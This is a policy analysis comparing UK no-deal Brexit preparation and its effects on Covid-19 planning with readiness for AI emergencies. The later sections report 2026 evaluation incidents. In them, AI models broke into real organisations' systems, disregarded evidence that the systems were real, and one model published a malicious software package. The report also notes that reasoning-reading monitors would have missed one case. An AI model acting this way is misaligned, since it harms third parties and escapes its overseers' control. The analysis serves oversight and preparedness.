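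Other waste never appeared in the accounts as a loss. Departments spent £1.8 billion on exit work between April and October 2019, some of it to restore what they had taken down in the spring. In one small example, PoliticsHome's *Government spent £200k putting cones on the M20 for Brexit day* reports that activating Operation Brock on 28 October cost £107,000 and removing it the next day cost £88,000. Nobody added up such costs across government.

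The loss from diverting staff is even harder to estimate. If 1,500 people on loan in October 2019 each cost £60,000 a year and stayed for three months, their pay would come to about £22 million. That is a small sum, and they would have been on the payroll anyway. The main loss was the work they left behind, including pandemic planning, which accounting rules don't require departments to report.

### Working out whether preparation pays

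Insurance suggests a simple way to decide how much preparation is worth buying. Preparing pays if

**p × r × L > C − S**

where:

- **p** is the probability of the emergency
- **r** is the share of the loss that preparation would avoid
- **L** is the loss if nobody prepares
- **C** is the cost of preparing
- **S** is the value that the preparations keep for other purposes.

The left side is the loss the government can expect to avoid, and the right side is the money it cannot recover. The transport department used a version of this calculation to make its case for the first ferry contracts, which held only if the chance of no deal was above about one in five.

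For no-deal preparation as a whole, C can be the £1.28 billion that the Treasury allocated. The probability and the share avoided have to be guesses, because nobody measured them. Suppose that the chance of no deal was 20%, that preparation would have avoided 10% of the loss, and that none of the spending had any other use. The loss would then have to be more than £64 billion for the preparation to pay:

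£1.28 billion ÷ (0.20 × 0.10) = £64 billion

If half of the spending was reusable, the figure falls to £32 billion. The result changes a great deal with the guesses:

| Chance of no deal (illustrative) | Share of loss avoided (illustrative) | Loss needed if nothing is reusable | Loss needed if half is reusable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | £128 billion | £64 billion |
| 20% | 10% | £64 billion | £32 billion |
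| 20% | 25% | £26 billion | £13 billion |
| 50% | 10% | £26 billion | £13 billion |

A loss of £64 billion would have been about 3% of Britain's annual national income, equivalent to the whole economy producing 12% less for three months. That is a large loss for a temporary disruption. L should include only losses that preparation could reduce, such as spoiled food and missed surgery. Operations centres and warehouses could not have reduced the loss from a permanent fall in trade with the EU.

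On the first set of guesses, the preparation looks hard to justify unless much of it was reusable. It looks much better if it would have avoided a quarter of the loss. People argued for three years about the probability of no deal but gave far less attention to the share of the loss that preparation would have avoided, which matters just as much. The government could have learned something about that share from exercises, for example by working out how much longer a hospital could keep going with the ferries than without them.

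The formula also assumes that preparing does not change the probability, but in this case it might have. Being ready to leave without a deal could have strengthened Britain's negotiating position and made an agreement more likely, or it could have made ministers more willing to take the risk.

### The border posts

Building for an event that was certain to happen also produced waste. The UK was due to leave the single market at the end of 2020, so the government planned customs checks on goods arriving from the EU and health checks on food, animals and plants, but nobody knew how much checking ministers would want.

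The government delayed the full import controls five times, the National Audit Office reported in May 2024. Ministers gave reasons such as letting businesses recover from Covid-19 and, later, the rising cost of living. In August 2023 they adopted a new system, which concentrated on riskier goods and so needed fewer checks. By then the government had built or bought sites to cope with peak demand, without good data on how much trade there would be. The auditors found that:

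- two sites at Dover, which had cost £62 million, were no longer necessary
- the tax authority had spent £258 million building and running eight temporary sites, for extra demand that did not fully appear
- port health authorities had recruited about 520 people to check food and plants and did not need 370 of them.

Officials did limit the damage. The tax authority closed four of the temporary sites early, and some surplus staff moved to other vacancies. The government also scrapped White Cliffs, one of the Dover sites, which is still a field. It had already paid £21 million for the land and £7 million for early work, including a search for Roman remains, according to Federalna's *„Zombi" objekti nakon Brexita koštali britanske porezne obveznike 100 miliona funti* (2026), a Bosnian broadcaster's summary of a Guardian investigation. BBC's *Brexit checks* reported the government's estimate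 that scrapping the project would save about £120 million.

Closing a site that had already opened was expensive, and could cost more than setting it up. Federalna reported that the Birmingham site cost £11 million to build and £6 million to close. At Ebbsfleet in Kent, turning a station car park into a lorry park cost £4 million, and closing it cost £6 million.

Some of the press coverage exaggerated how little the sites had done. The Irish Times' *UK wasted more than €100m on zombie Brexit border inspection posts* (2026) and Federalna both stated that five of the seven facilities were never used. But according to the government's *Inland border facilities update*, the Birmingham and North Weald sites supported customs checks when the UK first left the EU. They had done their job, and closed ahead of schedule because the larger sites at Sevington, in Kent, and Holyhead, in Wales, could cope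 without them.

Portsmouth's post is a clearer case of waste. It cost £23 million, including about £6 million from the city council. Its owners expected to recover the money by charging for inspections, but Federalna reported that staff there check about two trailers a day, compared with the 80 planned. The port's director said the building was so specialised that converting it would cost nearly as much as knocking it down.

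In May 2025 the UK and the EU agreed to work towards a deal that would remove most of the health checks. Officials at Defra, the environment department, suspended planned extra checks and told MPs that they expected to decommission some facilities. The Grocer, a trade magazine, reported that the British Ports Association wanted the government to repay more than £120 million that the industry had spent on new border posts. The two sides have since concluded the agreement, which is due to apply from 1 March 2028, according to Business Quarter's *UK–EU food agreement targets costly trade barriers* (2026).

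Even Sevington, the main site, faces an uncertain future. Tomlinson (2025), a Treasury minister, told Parliament in *Inland Border Facilities* that it had cost £154 million to build, including £70 million for the part that handles food and plants, and that the tax authority had spent a total of £495 million on inland sites by March 2025. Customs checks will move from Sevington to the Port of Dover and Eurotunnel's operator from early 2027, under the government's *Future customs infrastructure arrangements at Sevington and Holyhead inland border facilities* (2026). Food and plant checks will stay at Sevington for now, but most of that work will presumably disappear when the agreement takes effect.

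The posts were not simply a waste. The auditors found that delays to controls had increased the risk of animal and plant diseases reaching Britain. But the buildings alone did not remove that risk. MPs reported in the House of Commons' *UK-EU trade* that when Britain banned some German food products during an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in early 2025, the border's computer systems went on clearing them automatically for six days. The preparation had not included updating a list, which would have been quick and cheap.

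### What AI preparation costs and what it keeps

Britain has so far committed much less money to AI emergencies than it did to no deal. The £115 million that Narayan announced in September 2026 for agent incidents and one other programme is about 9% of the no-deal allocation. In the United States, CNAS wanted CAISI to have enough money to lead the response, but Congress would decide whether to provide it.

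The insurance formula can help to set these budgets even when people disagree about the risks. A minister can ask how likely an emergency would have to be for the spending to be worthwhile, instead of estimating its probability. Suppose that a sudden AI disruption would cost the country £20 billion and that the £115 million would avoid 10% of that loss. The £20 billion and the 10% are invented. The spending would be worthwhile if the chance of such a disruption, over the period the money covers, was above about 6%, or about 3% if half of what it bought was useful anyway. Somebody who thinks the chance is 5% and somebody who thinks it is 30% could then agree on the reusable half of the programme.

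The formula works less well for loss of control. Some researchers believe the damage could be almost unlimited, and a large enough L justifies any budget. For those scenarios it is more useful to compare possible measures by how much damage each would avoid per pound.

Raising S, the value a measure would have if no emergency came, is often the easiest way to make preparation worthwhile, so planners should ask what S is for each measure.

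| Preparation | Use in a year without an emergency | Value kept |
|---|---|---|
| List of which services use which AI model | Negotiating contracts; dealing with short outages | High, if somebody keeps it up to date |
| Regular practice at working without AI | Finding mistakes in the model's work | High |
| Trained reserve of officials | Floods, strikes and cyberattacks | High |
| Specialists who investigate AI incidents | Testing new models before release | High |
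| Protected copies of records | Recovering from ordinary cyberattacks | High |
| Reserved computing power | None, if it sits idle | Low |
| A purpose-built AI emergency centre | Little | Low |

Most of the high-value measures are also cheap, and the government should start with them. It can design the others to waste less. Universities could use the reserved computing power for research, on condition that they give it up within an hour in an emergency. An emergency centre could be a set of ordinary meeting rooms with good communications, because a specialised building might end up underused, like the border post at Portsmouth.

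The government could also hold most of its emergency money centrally, like the no-deal reserve, and agree beforehand on the conditions for releasing it. This would suit costs that arise during a disruption, such as overtime in benefits offices. It would not work for anything that takes months to arrange, because the money would come too late.

Companies and councils need to know who will pay if plans change. If the government asks hospitals' software suppliers to keep a second AI model ready and later drops the requirement, the suppliers will want their money back, as the ports do. The contracts should settle this at the start and include the cost of ending the arrangements.

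The Treasury should give spending on AI emergencies its own code in departments' accounts now, while the sums are small. Departments should also record how many days staff spend on the work and what they put off to do it. They could then report spending on precautions that were never used separately from money lost through mistakes, and Parliament could criticise the mistakes without discouraging ministers from taking precautions.

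## What carried over to Covid-19 and what was displaced

Departments did not record in their accounts the work they postponed to prepare for no deal, but the UK Covid-19 Inquiry later used memos, minutes and testimony to establish much of what had been postponed in pandemic planning. Health officials announced Britain's first two Covid-19 cases on 31 January 2020, the day the UK left the EU and less than six weeks after the government had stopped preparing for a no-deal exit. The pandemic is the closest thing there is to a test of whether preparing for one emergency helps with another.

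### Medicines and protective equipment

Matt Hancock, health secretary from July 2018 to June 2021, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that hospitals had come "within hours" of running out of intensive-care medicines during the pandemic. He thought they had avoided running out only because of what Steve Oldfield, the department's chief commercial officer, and his team had done in 2019 to prepare for no deal. Officials had learned which company held which drug and where, and already knew the suppliers.

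Hancock did not name the drugs or give any figures. The BBC (2023), fact-checking his statement, cited its earlier report that supplies of some anaesthetics were "stretched" in parts of the country by April 2020. Doctors at the time had instructions to switch immediately to alternatives for some of their usual drugs. So the shortage was real, but the evidence for "within hours" is Hancock's own statement.

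There is better evidence for the general point. The health department told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that it drew on its existing stockpiles in the pandemic and could quickly identify which drugs came from Wuhan, the Chinese city where the outbreak began. *Witness Statement of Clara Swinson* (Swinson, 2023) describes the National Supply Disruption Response, a unit the department had built to spot shortages early and work with suppliers to fix them. The unit was ready for each exit date but never needed. The department used it for protective equipment at the start of the pandemic, and it later supported the testing and vaccination programmes. Unlike Hancock's estimate, this evidence is about what the unit did and does not depend on guessing what would have happened without it.

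The department had to adapt some of what it reused. Its courier service could bring urgent goods only from the EU, so the department bought a new version that could bring them from anywhere in the world.

Knowing the suppliers also did little to help with the last stage of delivery. Protective equipment ran short in some places, although the country never ran out. One reason, according to Wormald (2023), was that the stockpile was held in a single warehouse without adequate arrangements for getting it to hospitals and care homes. The no-deal planners had known very little about social care, and that gap carried over. Hancock told the Inquiry that when the pandemic struck, his department did not know how many care homes were operating.

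### Staff and command routines

Oliver Dowden, the Cabinet Office minister responsible for resilience in the months before the pandemic, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that Yellowhammer had made the government "match fit". He said departments had got used to working together, holding daily XO meetings and receiving data continuously. He also believed that the government had recruited around 15,000 extra staff, whom it could then move to the pandemic response.

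CCS's director, Katharine Hammond, gave the same number for the civil servants who had received crisis training. The difference matters because recruits add to the workforce, whereas trained civil servants help only if their departments release them. Hammond's version is more likely to be right because she ran the operation, although departments also recruited thousands of people for exit work.

The health department's own emergency team is a clearer case. Wormald, its top official, gave the numbers:

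| Period | People in the emergency team |
|---|---|
| 2009–2018 | About 10–14 |
| Operation Yellowhammer | Up to 50 |
| Covid-19 | Up to 90 |

In early 2020, the team had to grow to less than twice its size. Without the Yellowhammer expansion, it would have had to grow to between six and nine times its size. It also had a shift rota and a wider pool of people with emergency training, both of which Swinson traced to the operations centre the department set up in January 2019. From February 2020, its staff worked from 7am to 10pm every day, with cover overnight. A larger team isn't necessarily better, but hiring and training 40 people during the first weeks of an epidemic would have been a serious distraction.

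When the pandemic began, CCS still had some of the people who had joined to staff Yellowhammer. They had finished their training and had not yet moved to other jobs. Hammond assigned them to the central response and to planning for excess deaths, and called them "invaluable". If the pandemic had arrived a year later, most of them would probably have left.

Hammond's operations team had also designed a data dashboard for Yellowhammer, separate from the one DExEU used to track preparations. The team never had to use it, but its platform became the foundation of the Covid-19 dashboard. The team had planned to prepare a version for each major risk, but the pandemic began before that work could start. Hammond admitted that they had perhaps underestimated how hard it would be to get good data for a pandemic. Adapting the software took only weeks, but someone still had to find the data and persuade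 its owners to share it.

The National Audit Office reported in September 2020 that the government had applied some of its lessons about governance from Brexit planning to its Covid-19 response. In March ministers had set up four separate groups, but by that summer they had replaced them with one committee for strategy and another for operations, the same division as between XS and XO. They therefore took a few months to return to a system they had used as recently as the previous October.

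### What officials stopped doing

In October 2016 more than 950 people had taken part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day test of how Britain would cope with a severe flu pandemic. It led to 22 recommendations, and in 2017 Theresa May's government created the Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to carry them out across departments. Hammond co-chaired it with a health department official.

The board was supposed to meet every six to eight weeks, but after November 2018 it did not meet for a year. At the November meeting, Hammond told members that no-deal planning had grown a great deal and would continue to grow. According to the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, published in July 2024, the chair reminded them that prioritising one area should not mean that others lost priority, though it is hard to see how that could have been avoided.

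Officials knew they were taking a risk. In September 2018 Hammond wrote to colleagues about telling ministers that there were "clear risks" in not taking the flu programme forward. On 10 January 2019 CCS advised David Lidington, then the senior Cabinet Office minister, to pause the "significant majority" of the work until Yellowhammer was over. In late March, two days before the first exit date, health officials briefed Chris Whitty, one of the department's most senior scientists, on his new temporary responsibility for flu and other dangerous infections. They gave him a list of what was continuing and what was on hold.

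The table shows what happened to some of this work. The last column is a judgement with the benefit of hindsight.

| Work | What happened to it | Likely value against Covid-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance for hospitals with too many patients | Stayed in draft | Low for the part on rationing care across the population, which hospitals did not need |
| Plans for adult social care | Officials did not turn the drafts into working arrangements | High |
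| Update of the 2011 flu strategy | Contributors sent in changes, but nobody worked them into the text | Low |
| Public communications strategy | Work stopped after the four chief medical officers had approved the content | Some |
| Pandemic checklist for businesses | Officials held it back because they were warning firms about other risks, including no deal | Some |
| Training and exercises for health emergencies | Stopped in September 2018 | High, though no-deal training partly replaced them |
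| Draft pandemic bill and plans for excess deaths | Continued | High; the government used both in 2020 |

Some of the damage was indirect. The Welsh flu board did not finish its work, apparently because officials thought they should wait for London to update the 2011 strategy. Northern Ireland paused its guidance for hospitals and social care throughout 2019 and had not restarted it when Covid-19 arrived. Scotland's flu board did not meet between November 2018 and June 2019, partly because of Yellowhammer and partly because officials were unavailable.

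Work on other risks stopped as well. The board of officials overseeing Britain's biological security strategy, published in July 2018, stopped meeting. Hammond told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that she had set aside a voluntary scheme for checking how well local resilience forums were prepared, which eighteen English forums had tried in 2018 and 2019. When Hancock asked to see local authorities' pandemic plans for social care in 2020, his minister for social care found only two, and thought both inadequate. A scheme with proper checks might have revealed these gaps a year earlier, although a voluntary one could easily have missed the worst-prepared areas.

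Ministers could not easily have noticed the pause. The flu board was meant to report to a committee of ministers on threats and hazards, but it sent no update in March 2019 because of work on EU exit. That committee ceased to exist in July, when Boris Johnson's government reorganised its committees. Hancock could not remember hearing that the board had stopped meeting, and Dowden could find no document telling him so. In May 2020, officials advising Hancock on publishing the Cygnus report attributed the delays to "competing priorities in civil contingencies". Hancock pointed to other emergencies, including a scandal over human body parts left at hospital sites, but accepted that the phrase covered Brexit.

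### Whether the paused work would have helped

Hancock argued that the pause did little harm because the flu plans were wrong. Cygnus had tested how to cope with a very large number of deaths, and nobody had asked how to stop the disease from spreading. He thought the updated strategy, had it been finished, would still have assumed that a pandemic could not be stopped.

He was probably right about the strategy, since Wormald confirmed that the drafts still concentrated on influenza. But care homes needed a plan for any disease that killed mainly old people, and firms would have had to manage staff absence whatever the virus. Hancock replied that social care's problems were too large for the outstanding actions to solve. This suggests that finishing the work would have brought only modest benefits, but in care homes even those could have saved many lives.

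The Inquiry was harsher, concluding that the UK would have been far better prepared if governments had properly learned from past exercises. But that judgement covered exercises going back to 2003, most of them long before Yellowhammer. The Inquiry also found that the flu programme was already running two years late, and that officials would have missed its 2018 deadline even without no-deal preparations. By January 2020, they had fully dealt with eight of the 22 Cygnus recommendations and partly dealt with six. Yellowhammer was only one reason for the slow progress. Work with hospitals had also slowed because NHS England was reorganising and its flu lead was on extended sick leave. One person's illness should not have been able to hold up planning for what the government considered the most serious natural hazard facing the country.

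Most of the witnesses had a stake in the account they gave. Hancock had approved the transfer of staff, so it suited him to believe that the work they left was of little use. Dowden had been the minister responsible for resilience, and was deputy prime minister when he gave evidence. Hammond and Swinson were judging the results of choices they had helped to make, since Hammond ran Yellowhammer while co-chairing the flu board, and Swinson led the health department's no-deal work while chairing its flu programme.

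Hammond's evidence is the most useful because she conceded something to each side. She thought it "arguable" that Yellowhammer had helped the Covid-19 response on balance, but accepted that finishing the flu programme would have left the country readier. She also listed other things her team could have done better, such as pressing the Treasury for an agreed way to release emergency money. The memos and minutes deserve more weight than anyone's memory because their writers did not know a pandemic was coming. They are good evidence of what officials stopped, but contain nothing about whether the stopped work would have mattered.

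The Inquiry had no stake in Brexit, but its job was to find faults in pandemic planning. Its lead lawyer said that judging the value of the no-deal preparations was outside its scope, so it never decided whether the trade-off was worthwhile.

Yellowhammer's overall effect on the pandemic response depends on how 2019 would have gone without it. The flu programme would have moved faster, but perhaps not by much. The health department would have entered the pandemic with a dozen emergency staff and a much weaker understanding of where its medicines came from. A senior Cabinet Office official counted at least 32 events since 2009 that had forced the office to move people between priorities, so another emergency might have taken the flu planners away anyway. Dowden also raised the possibility that Britain could have left without a deal, unprepared, and then faced the pandemic with its medical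 supplies already disrupted.

Hancock told the Inquiry that it was impossible to know whether the gains outweighed the losses. That seems right, but the government did not have to choose between no-deal planning and pandemic work. Hancock stressed that only a small number of people had moved off pandemic work, to show that the loss was small, but this also means that a small number of people could have kept the work going. Exit preparations cost at least £4.4 billion, so money was not the obstacle. Experienced planners were scarce, and the government would have needed to start training more of them in 2017.

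### General capacity and specific plans

People, supplier contacts and command routines carried over to Covid-19 best because they depended little on the cause of the emergency. Plans for a particular threat did worse, but some were more adaptable than they looked. Health researchers had seven "sleeping" contracts for studies, already prepared and approved, that would start only in a flu pandemic. The department activated four of them in February and March 2020, including telephone surveys of how well the public understood official advice. The studies worked for a coronavirus because their questions were broad. The 2011 strategy was harder to reuse because all of it was based on the assumption that nobody could stop the disease.

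Officials could not reuse Yellowhammer's figures for lorries at Dover when Covid-19 arrived. But the Civil Contingencies Secretariat was used to agreeing one set of planning assumptions for all departments, and this helped to align their plans in the early weeks of the pandemic.

The flu programme also included work that would have helped in many emergencies, such as local checks, health exercises and plans for care homes. Officials paused this work because it belonged to the flu programme. When a department has to choose what to stop, it should give more weight to what the work would be useful for than to which programme it belongs to.

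### The closure of the French border

Covid-19 also tested the Kent traffic plans. On 20 December 2020, eleven days before the transition period ended, France closed its border for 48 hours to travellers from the UK, including lorry drivers, because of a new variant. The two governments agreed on 22 December that drivers could cross with a recent negative test, and traffic began to move again the next day. By then thousands of lorries were waiting in Kent.

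For two days the closure was more severe than Yellowhammer's worst case, in which close to half of normal traffic would still have crossed, but it was much shorter. Highway officials and the police held lorries on the motorway and at Manston airfield, using the sites and methods they had prepared for customs delays, even though this queue had nothing to do with customs.

The arrangements for the drivers were much worse. Many spent Christmas in their cabs without enough toilets or food, and volunteers brought them meals. Nobody had planned to test thousands of drivers for a virus, so soldiers had to help set up testing at short notice. The plans dealt mainly with the lorries, but a plan for any long queue should have included the people in it.

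The closure did not test the rest of the no-deal planning. Customs rules had not changed yet, so it gave no evidence of how many traders had the right papers, and it lasted only two days, which was too short to threaten the medicine stocks.

### What would carry over to an AI emergency

The response to an AI emergency could draw on much of the same general capacity. Crisis managers who know how to run a night shift, brief a minister and write a situation report would be useful whether a model had failed or a virus had spread. If an attack by an AI agent stopped a drug company's computers, staff in the health department's supply unit would know who else made the drug. But they could do little for hospitals that had lost an AI model until departments had listed which services use which models.

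The dashboard shows why officials should start with the data. The government could build a screen showing AI outages across the country in a few days, but it would have nothing to display unless hospitals, councils and banks had agreed to report them. Officials should settle what each organisation will report, and how quickly, before spending money on software.

Sleeping contracts are worth copying. AISI could agree now with universities on studies that would begin the day an emergency was declared. One team might survey which public services had stopped working, and another might test on isolated copies of a model whether a proposed way of containing it worked. Security clearance, access to the model and permission to use people's data, which are difficult to arrange, would already be in place. The contracts should describe the problem broadly, because the next emergency is unlikely to match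 the scenario they were written for.

### What AI planning could displace

AI planning would compete for the same small groups of people as Yellowhammer did, and for some new ones.

Pandemic planners should be the last people moved to AI planning. One of the worst things a criminal could do with an AI system is develop a biological weapon, and the response would depend on hospitals, laboratories and stocks of protective equipment. Taking staff from pandemic work to write AI plans would weaken the country against one of the main dangers those plans were meant to address. An AI programme would need a body like the biological security board that stopped meeting because of Yellowhammer.

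AISI faces a similar conflict. Any week its specialists spend writing emergency plans is a week they can't spend testing new models. Too much planning could make an emergency more likely, because dangerous behaviour would go unnoticed before release. The institute should therefore advise on plans and leave most of the writing to crisis managers.

The National Cyber Security Centre would also be under pressure. Most of its work on agent incidents would help against ordinary criminals, but if its staff concentrated on a hypothetical escape by a powerful model, small organisations with ordinary security problems might get less help. Local resilience forums have even less spare capacity, since the same few planners deal with floods, strikes and power cuts.

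Some displacement is unavoidable, but the government can limit it. Before moving staff, a department should give ministers a list of the work that will stop, showing who is responsible for restarting each item and when. Two people should know each important piece of work well enough for either to continue it alone. Officials should finish anything that is nearly complete, as CCS did with the pandemic bill.

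Each pause also needs a fixed end date. Dowden defended the 2019 pause as temporary because no-deal planning would end with the deadline. But the deadline kept moving, and the flu board's pause lasted a year. AI planning has no deadline, so a pause "until the work is finished" could last indefinitely. Staff should return to their old work after three months unless a minister extends the pause in writing, with the list of stopped work attached.

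## Where AI disruption differs from no deal

An AI disruption would differ from a no-deal exit in several ways, including the lack of a deadline. Some of these differences make the experience of 2019 less useful, and others make it more relevant. A series of incidents in 2026, when AI models got into the computer systems of real organisations during security tests, helps to tell the two kinds apart. The damage was limited, but these incidents happened, unlike a no-deal exit, and the organisations involved have published much of the timeline.

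### The 2026 security tests

Developers give new models hacking exercises to find out how dangerous they would be if criminals used them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used the company Irregular for some of these tests. The models were supposed to attack fictional companies on a closed network, but an error left the network connected to the internet, and some models attacked real companies instead.

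On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and two days later Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 test runs for similar intrusions. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff had found three by the next day, the earliest from April. On 27 July Anthropic told Irregular and tried to contact the three affected organisations. It reached two, and neither had noticed the intrusion. In August, while collecting records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, staff found a fourth case that the search had missed.

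Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it thought the models had attacked real systems mainly because they believed they were in a simulation, and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. By September it had concluded that the models had disregarded strong evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. A minister who relied on the first account would have underestimated the problem for about six weeks.

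Meta confirmed its case in early August, after a press report. It blamed a "misconfiguration" by Irregular, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026), and told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full account after investigating. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May and that Irregular had told the developers involved in late July. Google did not confirm the intrusions until 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. According to the software developer and blogger Willison (2026), Google had contacted the companies but saw no need to tell the public, because the model had done no harm and had stopped after identifying the companies as real.

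| Case | When it happened | Who found it | When others learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, earliest of the first three | April | Anthropic, in July | Victims on 27 July; public on 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | Anthropic, in August | Public in September |
| Google | May | Irregular says it told the developers in late July | Public on 18 September |
| OpenAI, Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | Australian agency on 10 September |
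| AISI | 25–28 July | AISI's security team, on 28 July | Public in early August |

The AISI case was separate from Irregular's error, because the British institute had deliberately given the models internet access. In 10 of 122 test runs, the models went beyond the exercise and targeted real people or organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

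Governments were otherwise mostly slow to get involved. In its July post, Anthropic listed the organisations it had told and mentioned no public authority. In the United States, Congress has been the most visible public body. In August, 51 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic to demand an explanation (Stanciuc, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). In November, 26 members of the House, seven of them Republicans, founded a caucus on AI safety (Smalley, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, 2026). These are useful ways to learn from an incident, but a congressional committee cannot run the response to one.

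Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs a breach of an Australian government system from emails that a minister gave to parliament. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, but did not email the agency until 10 September. It wrote to an address for tips from the public, and staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that the company had taken too long, according to Associated Press' *Expressed my disappointment* (2026).

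### Date

No-deal planners could count back from exit day, even though it moved three times. An AI disruption could come on any day, and nobody could ask for an extension. The lessons about building up to a deadline are therefore less useful, and those about reserves and regular exercises matter more. A government cannot borrow thousands of civil servants for the last three months before an event with no date, so it needs a smaller team that is always ready.

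The release of a new model is an unreliable substitute for exit day, because incidents can happen before it. Finley (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, reported that President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release. But the 2026 incidents happened during testing, and the January case involved an early version of a model, so a plan that started on release day would have missed them.

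The start of a risky test would be a better date, because the developer chooses it and can postpone it if the safeguards are not ready. The developer could also tell the national cyber security agency beforehand, so that the agency knows when to watch for trouble.

### Cause

A no-deal exit had one cause, a change in legal status, and officials could trace its effects from French customs checks to lorry traffic to medicine supplies. An AI disruption could begin with a power failure, a court order, a theft or a model that fails to follow its instructions. Planners cannot write detailed assumptions for each cause, so the no-deal lesson about detailed planning assumptions is weaker for AI. A hospital can still prepare for the effects because, whatever the cause, its AI service will either stop or keep running but no longer be trustworthy.

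One contractor's error affected four developers, so the 2026 incidents had fewer causes than the number of companies suggests. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, told a House committee in December that the incidents "trace back to human decisions". People had designed the test environments, set the objectives and supervised the runs, as Johnson reported in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026). AISI admitted that it had not reconsidered internet access quickly enough as models became more capable.

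Human error does not explain what the models did once they were online. Anthropic simulated part of the most serious incident, which involved its Mythos 5 model. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. Better safeguards on tests would prevent many incidents, but planners should also prepare for a model that causes harm when a safeguard fails.

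### Control

The British government was a party to the Brexit negotiations and could, with the EU's agreement, get more time or leave with a deal. It has no such role in AI, where private companies build and run the leading models and decide when to test them. In these incidents, the companies also mostly decided when to tell anyone.

The companies had trouble controlling the tests. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so they had different expectations of how the tests would run. This resembles the border in 2019, where several bodies shared the work and nobody had authority over all of it. It strengthens the lesson about unclear responsibility, but a minister who can direct other departments would solve only part of the problem, because they could not direct Irregular.

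The difference also makes the lessons about sharing information more important. In 2018 DExEU kept its progress reports from other departments, but the government at least had them. The government might know nothing about an AI incident until a company chose to report it.

Google had some reason to stay quiet, since readers could easily miss a serious mistake if companies published every harmless one. But a developer is a poor judge of whether its own mistake matters to others. Without alarming the public, a confidential report to a public body would have shown officials that one contractor was involved in several incidents, though the new state reporting laws might not have required such a report.

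### Speed

Yellowhammer's planners expected lorry queues to build up within a day and last for months. AI-assisted attackers can cause harm much faster. Criminals using AI agents stole thousands of login credentials in less than six hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026).

The test incidents were slower. The runs in Anthropic's cases each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and Willison reported that Hugging Face's intruder was active for five days. Someone could have stopped any of these if they had noticed. Discovery took most of the time. In Australia, the prime minister's office heard of the intrusion three months after it happened. OpenAI accounted for 83 days of that delay and the government for nine.

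A command system like Yellowhammer's, which was due to start before exit day, would therefore be of little use until somebody raised the alarm. The speed of an AI disruption strengthens the case for constant monitoring and for letting junior staff act alone. AISI's staff shut down their tests without needing a committee of ministers. A body like XO could still decide what to do in the following days, but it would be too slow for the first hour.

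Automatic monitoring has limits too. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block an action as a model attempts it, reliably caught behaviour like that in its incidents. But other monitors, which read a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led them to treat the episode as a simulation.

### Place

No-deal planners knew that the worst queues would form in Kent, so they could prepare a motorway and an airfield there. Nobody could have known where to prepare for the 2026 incidents. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company that the model had no information about.

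This makes the lessons about physical preparation less useful, since a country cannot build an Operation Brock for the internet. But the large software platforms work somewhat like ports, because much of the world's code passes through them. The library's security system removed the package after about an hour. In the AISI case, GitHub, a site where programmers share code, helped remove what the agents had left behind and warn its users. Emergency planners should know whom to call at these companies and at AI developers.

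Local forums would still matter in an AI disruption, because effects such as a hospital losing access to its records would be local. But the cause might be in another country, beyond the reach of their own government. No-deal planners had a milder version of this problem, because officials were unsure who was handling contact with EU member states. For an AI emergency, it is more important to decide early who will handle contact with other governments, and the channel for AI incidents between the United States and China shows that even rivals can see the need.

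### Recovery

A trade deal could have ended the disruption from a no-deal Brexit. Without a deal, planners expected traffic to take up to a year to recover. A developer can end some AI disruptions just as cleanly by withdrawing a model that runs on its own servers.

Damage from an AI model may remain after the model stops running. In the AISI tests, one agent left messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so it still affected them after its run ended. Ordinary software can also cause lasting damage. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike withdrew a faulty update within about 80 minutes, but engineers had to repair many computers by hand, and some airlines and hospitals took days to recover.

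Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release, because users have their own copies. Willison wrote in July 2026 that Kimi K3, a new open-weight model, could compete with the best proprietary ones. Somani and colleagues warned in 2025 that open-weight models are harder to monitor, because anyone can modify them with little oversight.

The comparison with no deal is weakest for disruptions that don't end. The medicine stocks and ferry contracts were meant to keep the country going until something better was in place, which makes sense when a disruption is temporary. If criminals can use a dangerous model indefinitely, the country needs permanent protection, such as better security at hospitals and water companies. Reserving a month's computing power would help if a useful model were lost, but it wouldn't protect against a harmful one.

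### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Politics made the no-deal plans harder to write, publish and staff, and it is already affecting AI preparation. The Pentagon has designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, meaning that it regards the company as a danger to military systems. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026), the dispute began when Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions.

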